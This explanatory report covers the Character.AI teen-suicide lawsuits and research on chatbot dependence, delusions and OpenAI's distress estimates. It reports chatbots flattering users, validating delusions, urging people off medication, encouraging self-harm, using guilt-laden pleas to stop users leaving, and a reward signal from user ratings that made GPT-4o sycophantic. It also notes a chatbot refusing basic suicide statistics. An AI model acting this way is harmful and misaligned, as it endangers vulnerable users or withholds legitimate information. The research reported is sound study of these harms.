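### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

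The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the whole lawsuit, relying on users' right to receive speech. A litigant usually cannot assert other people's rights, but the Supreme Court has often let sellers defend the rights of their customers. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), for example, it let a beer vendor challenge a law that set a higher drinking age for men than for women. Conway ruled that Character Technologies could likewise assert its users' rights, because Garcia wanted to restrict what they could receive.

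The defendants still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. They compared Character.AI to video games and social media, which the Supreme Court has protected. Conway replied that they had to explain how the chatbot resembled those media. The Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and she asked whether text from a language model is expressive in the same sense.

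Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett wrote that when people write an algorithm to remove a certain viewpoint, the algorithm carries out their expressive choice. She was less sure about a company that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the model determine what is hateful, because then no human may have chosen to exclude a particular view. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like this second case and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage". She left the question open and allowed the defendants to raise it again with evidence.

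The argument against protecting chatbot output as speech is that it has no human speaker. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief to the court that a language model produces text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. It added that works no human created already get no copyright protection. Garcia's lawyers cited a 1983 appeals court decision about Blackie, a supposedly talking cat, in which the judges noted that a cat has no free-speech rights. The company's lawyers dismissed this as "three cursory sentences in a humorous footnote" that did not address listeners' rights, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The copyright comparison has the same weakness, because copyright belongs to authors, while the First Amendment also protects people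 who want to read or listen.

Goldman considers it obvious that words strung together are speech. He thinks the only open question is who the speaker is, and that the defendants gave up some of their best arguments by not claiming to be the speakers themselves, since companies have free-speech rights too. He also points out that Barrett's opinion is not law, because she wrote only for herself. If chatbot output were not speech, the First Amendment would not stop a legislature from forbidding chatbots to criticise its members, which is a good reason not to exclude such output from the amendment altogether.

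But *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026), which argues that the First Amendment does protect chatbot output, concludes that this protection would probably defeat most injury claims, including negligence, unless the plaintiff could meet the demanding test for incitement. Even Goldman is uncomfortable relying on a listener's right to receive speech when the listener was allegedly addicted to the content and harmed himself.

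Courts can take a position between these extremes. Even if they treat a character's replies as speech, they could hold a provider liable for design choices that don't depend on what the character says, such as leaving out parental controls. They could also allow lawsuits over false statements of fact, such as a chatbot's statement that it is a licensed therapist, because the First Amendment does not protect fraud. This approach relies on the same distinction between design and expression that Conway drew for product liability, and it has the same difficulties with human mannerisms.

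### Section 230

Garcia's lawyers anticipated a Section 230 defence, writing in the original complaint that Character.AI was an "information content provider" and that the claims arose from its own activities, not those of third parties. Conway did not mention Section 230 in the 49-page order, and the defendants do not appear to have relied on it in their motions. The ruling is therefore not authority on whether Section 230 covers chatbot output.

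A Section 230 defence would have fitted badly with the defendants' free-speech argument. It would have required them to say that someone else supplied the chatbot's text, while in their free-speech argument they avoided taking a position on who creates it. Users design many Character.AI characters, but Garcia alleged that even these depend mainly on the company's programming and training data.

### The other families and the settlements

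On 9 December 2024, Garcia's lawyers filed a second case for the parents of a 17-year-old boy and an 11-year-old girl, *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), in a Texas federal court. The boy's mother alleged that Character.AI chatbots encouraged him to harm himself and turned him against his family and church. One allegedly told him that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. The girl's parent alleged that the company exposed her to sexual content and collected her data in breach of the federal children's privacy law. The families asked the court to take the app offline until the company fixed its dangers.

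Three more families sued on 15 September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. In *Montoya*, one of the Colorado cases, the family of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta alleged that Character.AI was to blame for her death by suicide in November 2023, three months before Sewell's.

In Florida, Conway had given the founders 90 days to renew their argument that her court had no personal jurisdiction over them, while Garcia gathered evidence on how far they had controlled the company. One founder renewed the argument in August 2025, and Garcia was still opposing him that December, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

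On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle", as Dawn reported. The defendants also settled the other four cases in Texas, Colorado and New York, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. The court closed the Florida case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In February an Orlando law firm claimed a share of the pending settlement, and the judge ordered it to produce supporting documents.

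The families' law firm and Character.AI issued a joint statement, quoted by Calvert, that praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teenage safety. By then the company had stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. The statement is weak evidence of how well the safeguards worked, because the two signatories had just agreed to end their dispute. The settlements are also weak evidence of fault, because companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial and the risk of an unfavourable precedent. No court made a finding against the defendants.

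Garcia's case was dismissed with prejudice on 15 October 2026, three days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. The dismissal bars her from suing again on the same claims. The settlement terms remain undisclosed.

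## From March 2025: measuring emotional dependence on chatbots

Because the Character.AI cases settled, no court heard evidence on whether a companion chatbot makes people dependent or lonelier. The early studies of Replika could not establish this either, because they covered people who had already chosen the app. A randomised trial can come closer because researchers assign participants to conditions by chance. The groups therefore start out alike on average, and a later difference between them probably comes from the condition.

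### The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI

In March 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a randomised trial of ChatGPT with 981 adults. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial in full. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper led by OpenAI, summarises the trial and adds an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use.

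Participants received a ChatGPT account, had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and earned $100 for finishing. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, and about three in five did not complete the study.

Participants were randomly assigned to one of three versions of the chatbot: one that communicated by text, one with a neutral and professional voice, or one with a more engaging voice. They were also randomly assigned a type of conversation. Some received personal prompts, such as a request for help reflecting on a treasured memory, others received practical ones, such as how to budget, and the rest could talk about anything. Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people.

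Questionnaires measured four outcomes: loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic (compulsive or unhealthy) use. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, so they missed any change in the first few days.

In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. In the first version, they had reported that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, after adjusting for how long they used the chatbot. That adjustment is risky because the assigned condition affects how long people use it. If an engaging voice keeps lonely people talking when they would have given up on text, voice and text users who talk for an hour a day are no longer comparable.

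The lack of an effect does not show that ChatGPT is harmless. On average, participants ended the month less lonely but also socialised less. Because every group used ChatGPT, the study cannot show whether it caused either change. Phang and colleagues also say that 28 days may be too short and that assigning topics probably reduced emotional use, which is normally voluntary.

Whatever their assigned condition, people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study. In the most active groups, contact with other people fell and dependence rose by statistically significant amounts.

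This second result cannot show cause, because participants were not randomly assigned to be heavy users. A breakup during the study, for example, could lead a participant both to see fewer people and to use ChatGPT more. Loneliness can also lead to heavier use, and Phang and colleagues found that people who had less social contact at the start used the chatbot slightly more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' starting levels, but that does not control for events during the month. The link was also modest. The correlation between time spent and change in social contact was −0.22, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation.

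### A small group accounts for most emotional use

In the other half of their study, Phang and colleagues looked at how people use ChatGPT outside an experiment. They had a language model label more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. No person read the conversations. The researchers focused on people who were among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day.

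Even among about 6,000 of these heavy users, most showed a given sign rarely or never. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, most users' habits changed little, but the use of small groups became either more emotional or less emotional.

The team also received 4,076 responses to a survey that popped up on ChatGPT's website. Only a minority of both heavy and ordinary users considered ChatGPT a friend, but the conversations of those who did contained more signs of emotion. The responses came only from people who chose to answer, and the survey did not appear in the phone app, where OpenAI had first offered the voice mode.

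Phang and colleagues found that, in ordinary use, most emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. In their trial, which assigned voice at random, they found no clear sign that voice made users more emotional. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose to speak, which would explain the correlation in ordinary use.

OpenAI's staff led this analysis of the company's own product, using data outsiders cannot see. But its main finding is uncomfortable for any provider, because it implies that an average across all users can look reassuring while a small group is in trouble.

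### Warm and cold versions of the same chatbot

The UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether a chatbot's manner causes attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a freely available model, Llama 3.1, with a steering vector. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to shift its style. Adding this one made the model joke, confide, claim experiences of its own and show an interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers made five versions of the model by varying the strength, or dose, of the vector.

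They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults, a sample that matched the census, to one version each for four weeks of short weekday conversations. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model could use their earlier chats. In a separate trial, 1,506 people talked with a model once and answered questions a month later.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Attachment still grew, as users of warm versions felt 6 points sadder than users of cold versions when conversations ended, and this gap widened during the month. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Participants' odds of doing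 this were about twice those of people who had talked with a model only once.

Using a warm version of the chatbot for a month made no measurable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection. This finding is more informative than the null result in the MIT trial because the sample was larger and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but very small average effects on emotional health. People felt slightly better just after talking to a warm version, but this effect shrank over the month.

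For 23% of participants, sadness at parting from the chatbot rose while enjoyment fell. Kirk and colleagues call this pattern a signal of "dependency formation", a term that describes the direction of people's ratings and is not a diagnosis. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 people given both a warm version and personal conversations.

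This finding is compatible with the MIT trial, where a more engaging voice did not increase dependence. Kirk and colleagues compared warm models with deliberately cold ones, a larger contrast than that between two styles of ChatGPT's voice. They also asked about sadness at parting, which can rise well before a person meets a stricter definition of dependence.

### Less AI, or a person instead

Kirk and colleagues lacked a group that used no AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, a trial from November 2026, came closer to that comparison by asking some people to give up AI for two weeks and others for a single day. Loneliness fell more in the two-week group, which also had more social interaction. The trial supports the idea that chatbots displace time with people. However, the difference in loneliness was small, and participants knew which group they were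 in, which may have affected their answers.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either chatted with Replika or played word games every day for three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on their social health. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming than the chatbot. These findings are evidence against the idea that most people who try companion chatbots become dependent on them, although volunteers assigned to an app may care less about it than people who seek it out.

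SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a trial led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia. For two weeks, nearly 300 first-semester students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with an AI companion designed to be highly supportive, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely, and the companion did no better than the journal.

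Flattery from chatbots may also affect how people see their friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) covers five studies with 3,075 people, including a three-week study of a sample that matched the US census. People who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real-world social contact, and by the end they were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. When participants could choose, most picked the sycophantic version because the conversation was easy and they felt understood.

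### Studies that followed users for a year

Trials last weeks, but some people use AI companions for years. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI twice, about a year apart. Sustained use for companionship predicted less contact with people, which predicted lower well-being. The researchers counted the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots as having zero use, and the results held without them.

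Only 439 people answered the second survey. The results would make companionship look worse than it is if people who were doing well lost interest and left, or better than it is if the most troubled users left. The researchers applied a statistical correction for dropout, but it depends on assumptions about why people left.

Another study followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. Greater chatbot use predicted later loneliness, and loneliness predicted later chatbot use, according to *do ai companions make loneliness worse* (Moen, 2026), an article from the maker of a wellness app. Repeated surveys like these can establish which change came first, but they cannot rule out that something else caused both, such as an illness that gradually confines someone to the house.

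In August 2026 a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* linked confiding in an AI companion to low well-being, especially among people with few human contacts. The association alone does not show that confiding lowers well-being, because people in distress have more to confide. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) nonetheless treats it as evidence that confiding in a machine works "in the wrong direction".

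### Pleas not to leave

Julian De Freitas and his team at Harvard studied an engagement feature that appears when a user tries to end a conversation. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), they had a GPT model play the user on six companion apps. After a few exchanges, it announced that it was leaving, with a line such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones by hand into six tactics:

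- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user will miss, such as a secret or a photo
- implying that the user's departure hurts the chatbot
- pressing the user to answer a question
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm

Five of the six apps used these tactics, in about 37% of farewells on average. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, did not use them, so a company can evidently build such a product without them.

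The team then tested the tactics on about 3,300 American adults. After people tried to leave, manipulative replies led them to send up to 14 times as many messages as a plain goodbye did. The baseline is very low, since people rarely write much after a plain goodbye. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, kept them in the conversation. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would abandon the app, which gives providers a commercial reason to avoid them.

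These experiments are good evidence that a farewell message can prolong a conversation, and some 2026 state laws restrict such messages. But the experiments do not measure dependence, because a person who stays for a few irritated replies may never open the app again.

### Evidence of benefit

The clearest benefit is immediate relief. According to Moen, experiments have found that a brief chat with an AI companion eases loneliness roughly as well as a conversation with a human. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, describes the relief as temporary and greatest when users feel heard. These findings are compatible with the null results after several weeks, because a chat can ease someone's loneliness for an evening without giving them a lasting friendship.

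Some evidence also suggests that lonely people benefit most from AI companions. A large survey of Japanese adults, cited in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, found that users of AI companions reported higher well-being, and that this link was strongest among the loneliest. Like the surveys that suggest harm, it cannot show whether companion use or the difference in well-being came first.

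The strongest evidence of lasting benefit comes from a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to treat mental illness. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues published the trial in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They enrolled 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, while the others waited for access. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among users at risk of an eating disorder. All three groups improved more than the people on the waiting list. Users rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a human therapist.

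This result does not apply to companion apps, mainly because Therabot was a different kind of product. The Dartmouth team trained it on conversations that specialists had written to follow established methods of therapy. The team built it to reduce symptoms and had no subscriptions to sell. A companion character follows whatever persona a company or another user has given it.

The team also excluded people who were actively suicidal or psychotic, and staff monitored the conversations. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as talk of suicide, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply from the chatbot. On an unsupervised app, no staff would have intervened. Comparing users with people on a waiting list is another weakness, because people who receive any attention often improve more than people told to wait.

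A strong bond with a chatbot is therefore not harmful in itself. It accompanied recovery in the Therabot trial, but in the British trial, attachment to a warm model brought no measurable gain in health. Kirk and colleagues say their findings apply to general-purpose AI used for emotional support, not to AI trained for therapy.

### Minors

The plaintiffs in the first lawsuits were mostly parents of teenagers, but the main research trials enrolled adults. The youngest participants in Li's trial were probably new university students. An average effect on adults in their thirties may not apply to a 14-year-old having a first romance with a fictional character.

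Researchers have good reasons for caution. They need parents' consent, which is awkward to ask for when a teenager has kept the chatbot secret. An ethics board may also refuse to let them assign children to use a product suspected of causing harm. Asking teenagers who already use chatbots to stop for two weeks, as participants did in the 2026 trial, would raise fewer objections.

For now, the evidence on minors consists mostly of surveys, teenagers' own accounts and lawsuits. In a comment to Virginia's legislature, Common Sense Media said that 30% of teenagers like AI companions at least as much as people. This figure measures an attitude and does not show a loss of control. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, cite earlier work that found addiction-like behaviour in some young users, which they describe as extreme cases.

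### Who becomes dependent, and through which features

Researchers still disagree about what to count as dependence. Milton and colleagues questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 called themselves dependent, but they did not score as dependent on existing scales. They mostly described constant use and handing over tasks they could once do themselves, and few said they used chatbots to manage their feelings. A survey that asks people whether they are dependent on AI may therefore count people who rely on it for tasks, such as students who cannot write an essay without it.

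A review of 12 studies, reported by Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, accepts that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots but concludes that research has not shown either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. "Emotional dependence" is best read as a description of the distress and reliance that some users report, not as an established disorder.

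Loneliness is the most consistent warning sign of emotional dependence. In the MIT trial, people who started out lonelier had more emotional conversations with ChatGPT. Those who trusted the chatbot more, or were more drawn to it socially, also reported more dependence. But most lonely people in these studies did not become dependent, and lonely people may also be the ones who benefit. A provider that shut out lonely users would exclude people who may benefit along with those at risk.

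Users' own accounts suggest how support can turn into dependence. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes people who confided in a companion, felt supported and came back for reassurance. Some were heartbroken when its replies seemed colder. One participant was sad about "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else". Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, found similar stories of relapse and recovery in 2,428 Reddit posts. The posts came from two forums about the harms of AI, one devoted to chatbot addiction, so they cannot show how common these experiences are.

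Among design features, a warm, human-like manner has the strongest evidence of affecting attachment, because Kirk and colleagues randomly varied it and attachment changed. The effect peaked at moderate warmth and fell when the model became effusive. The typical model released in 2025 was more than halfway to that peak, and models had been getting warmer each year.

Discussing personal matters instead of policy also raised reliance on the chatbot, by almost 9 points, about three times as much as a warm manner did. People who bring their troubles to a general-purpose chatbot every day can therefore come to rely on it more, even if it has no persona or romantic storyline.

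The evidence that voice and memory increase dependence is weaker. Assigning people to a voice chatbot had no significant effect in the MIT trial, and giving the chatbot access to earlier chats made little difference to attachment in the British trial. People felt that a warm chatbot was more tailored to them even when it had no memory. This evidence suggests that a rule limiting memory but not the chatbot's manner would do little to prevent dependence.

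## From April 2025: evidence on delusions and suicidal users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began to withdraw the update, which had made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. In screenshots users posted, ChatGPT praised one person for stopping their medication. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

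### How training on approval produced the April model

When OpenAI refines its models with reinforcement learning, it combines several scores, or reward signals, for things like accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

Suppose a user writes that all his colleagues are plotting against him. The chatbot could agree and praise his insight, or ask what else might explain their behaviour. If users tend to give the first answer a thumbs-up, training on those ratings makes agreement more likely in similar conversations, even though nobody at OpenAI wanted that. OpenAI's early assessment was that the thumbs-up signal and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

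OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but their approval was unlikely to reveal that the model was geared toward winning approval. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called that decision wrong.

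The faulty version was live for only a few days, so it cannot explain cases that developed over months. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, and most of the conversations that researchers later collected from deluded users were with GPT-4o.

### How a long conversation may reinforce a delusion

Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, propose a "delusional feedback loop" in which a chatbot validates a vulnerable person's distorted belief and repetition strengthens it. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, add that chatbots make up facts, which can give the belief false support.

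In a hypothetical case, a man who is sleeping badly asks ChatGPT whether a pattern he has noticed in prime numbers is new. The chatbot calls the idea original and suggests where it might lead, so he returns with a bigger claim. The model bases each reply on the whole conversation, including its own earlier praise, which makes more praise likelier than a sudden objection. When he asks whether he is imagining things, the chatbot reassures him, and he takes this as a second opinion even though it comes from the same chatbot.

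He starts working on the theory at night, sleeps even less, and sees fewer of the people who might tell him he is wrong. When he opens a new conversation, the app's memory, or text he pastes in, brings the theory back. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift like this over days or weeks, usually without a single tipping point. A safety check applied to one message at a time could therefore miss the problem.

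Kartik Chandra and colleagues published a mathematical model in February 2026 in which even a perfectly rational user could spiral into a false belief if the chatbot tended to agree with them.

To test the chatbot's part in the loop, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, had newer models write the next reply in real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. When the team added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the rate at which the models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Adding 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points, even after the team adjusted for how often the original chatbot had already replied that way. The experiment did not test how these replies affect people.

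### Press reports and clinicians' cases

The first evidence about people came from newspapers. In November 2025 the New York Times counted nearly 50 people who had had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press coverage, found that suicidal thoughts and behaviour were the most common outcome. According to Abesadze and colleagues, the review covered 36 cases, most involving males.

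These counts cannot show how common such crises are. Journalists look for dramatic stories, and grieving families who blame a chatbot are more likely to contact them than families who don't. The counts also overlap, because many outlets covered the same people. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists also described mostly negative experiences to the New York Times, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). But clinicians with a worrying case had more reason to reply.

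Case reports are better evidence about individuals, because a clinician has examined the patient and sometimes read the conversations. *You're Not Crazy* describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she was communicating with a dead relative. She had been taking prescribed stimulants and had spent two nearly sleepless nights talking with GPT-4o, which told her she was not crazy. Her delusions cleared up after hospital treatment with antipsychotics. They returned three months later, after she had stopped the antipsychotics, restarted the stimulants and kept using chatbots intensively.

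In other cases too, the patient had more than one possible cause of illness:

- Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested over three months that she had supernatural powers. She also arrived at hospital with a fever, a racing heart and a week of total insomnia.
- *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* concerns a patient whose clinicians considered the chatbot a contributing factor and not the main cause.
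- Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, treated a 19-year-old man who was already psychotic when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. It supported his fear of medication and encouraged him not to take it. He improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection and helped him rebuild contact with people.

The last case points to a different kind of harm. Even a chatbot that had no part in starting an illness can make it worse by undermining treatment.

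The 35 reported "instances" that Abesadze and colleagues describe are publications, not patients. They include opinion articles, a survey of 1,004 Chinese students, the press review and the two larger studies described next.

### Danish patient records

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who in 2023 predicted chatbot-fuelled delusions, later looked for them in patient records. His team searched the notes of all 53,974 people who had contact with one Danish region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. The search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, and the team found 181 matching notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read each note separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

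The researchers judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. The main problem was delusions in 11, suicidality or self-harm in six and an eating disorder in five. They also found in the notes 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

This search is more systematic than press coverage because it covered every patient in the service. But 38 out of 53,974 is not a rate of harm, since clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots and may not have written down what they heard. Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. He also thinks part of the rise in such notes reflects greater awareness among staff. Clinicians may also have blamed a chatbot that had made no difference.

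Bergson, Vassall and colleagues did a similar search of records up to April 2026 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee (*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, 2026). They knew of only one earlier published analysis of this kind, the Danish one. Both studies depend on what clinicians chose to record.

### The conversations of 19 affected users

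Medical notes rarely include the chatbot conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm. About four in five conversations were with GPT-4o. Nine users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and one died by suicide. The Stanford-led team defined 28 behaviours and used a language model to label every message.

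By these labels, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. In 21.2% of their messages, chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient, and in 37.5% they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages. Conversations continued more than twice as long after romantic messages, possibly because romance kept people talking or because people who were already absorbed became romantic.

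The researchers checked by hand the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. The paper gives two different figures for how often the chatbot encouraged these thoughts, 17% and 33%.

These percentages cannot be generalised to ordinary users because many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, journalists referred others, and the team excluded logs that showed no delusions. The study had no comparison group, so flattery may be just as common in harmless conversations. The automatic labels matched the majority human label on 77.9% of the messages the team checked. The logs do provide a direct record of chatbots endorsing false beliefs, which the press and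 medical notes mostly describe second-hand.

### Cause, aggravation or coincidence

A chatbot might trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, worsen an existing illness, or just happen to be what an ill person talks to. Each of these may happen in some people.

Some cases must be coincidence. Technology featured in delusions long before chatbots, and a 1919 paper describes patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. Mania also makes people sleep less and talk more, so thousands of late-night messages may be a symptom. A 2019 review of international studies found about 27 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people each year. At that rate, a product with 800 million users would have over 200,000 new cases among them each year even if chatbots had no effect. A few dozen reported cases are therefore too few to show, by number alone,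 that chatbots cause psychosis.

The evidence that chatbots worsen existing illness is stronger. In several cases, the chatbot's messages agreed with a delusion or opposed treatment while the patient was getting worse. Psychiatrists would worry about a relative who did the same every evening. Østergaard told Aarhus University that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, though he accepts that his study does not prove causation. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The review is right that neither has been proven, but doctors often have to warn patients before there is proof.

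The claim that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people has the least support. The 26-year-old woman's case is among the best-documented new ones, but chatbot use, lack of sleep and stimulants were all present both times she fell ill, and either of the last two can bring on psychosis. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study by UCSF and Stanford researchers that should help, because it will compare patients' conversations with their medical histories.

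Whether a chatbot causes psychosis or only worsens it matters less in court than in medicine. Under American negligence law, a defendant who carelessly worsens an existing illness is liable for the worsening. A plaintiff therefore has to prove that a chatbot made a particular person worse, but not that it made a healthy person psychotic.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The company had reported more than 800 million weekly users the month before, according to *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025). The table applies OpenAI's percentages to that number.

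| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so their numbers cannot be added together. The numbers also include false alarms. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 users are in crisis. If a detector finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag about 180 people, more than half of whom are not in crisis. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and warns that small changes in its methods could change the estimates substantially.

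Most population surveys cover a year, so their results are hard to compare with weekly figures. In a 2023 federal survey, 5.0% of American adults said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year, and 1.4% had made a plan. If that 1.4% each revealed their plans to ChatGPT in five or six different weeks of the year, the weekly share would be about 0.15%. The National Institute of Mental Health estimates that schizophrenia and related disorders affect 0.25% to 0.64% of Americans, and that 2.8% of adults have bipolar disorder in a given year. OpenAI's 0.07% figure for psychosis and mania is much lower, as expected, because most people with these disorders are not acutely ill in any one week. ChatGPT's users also live worldwide, so American rates are only a rough guide. The comparison doesn't suggest that ChatGPT's users are unusually ill, but it is too crude to rule that out.

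These figures count people who showed distress, including some whom ChatGPT may have helped and many whom it did not affect, so they don't measure the harm it caused. They also miss anyone who got worse without saying anything the detector recognised, such as a man who discussed only prime numbers. To estimate harm, researchers would need data on what happened to users afterwards and on similar people who didn't use ChatGPT for comparison, but OpenAI published neither.

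The estimates are relevant to foreseeability in negligence cases because OpenAI has publicly acknowledged since October 2025 that very large numbers of people with suicidal plans probably use its product every week.

### How chatbots answer single messages

Researchers can write the user's messages themselves to test chatbots' replies without putting anyone at risk. Ryan McBain's team at RAND, which also ran two of the surveys of young people, published one such test in August 2025. Thirteen clinicians graded 30 questions about suicide by how dangerous a direct answer could be. The lowest-risk questions included requests for national statistics, and the highest-risk questions were those whose answers could directly help someone to die. The team asked 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times.

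No chatbot directly answered any of the highest-risk questions, while ChatGPT and Claude directly answered all of the lowest-risk ones. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the intermediate risk levels. Claude was the most likely to answer directly. Gemini was by far the least likely, and sometimes declined to give even basic statistics. A direct answer is not always harmful, since a worried parent may need one. The test used single questions, so it did not measure how chatbots respond when a user keeps asking.

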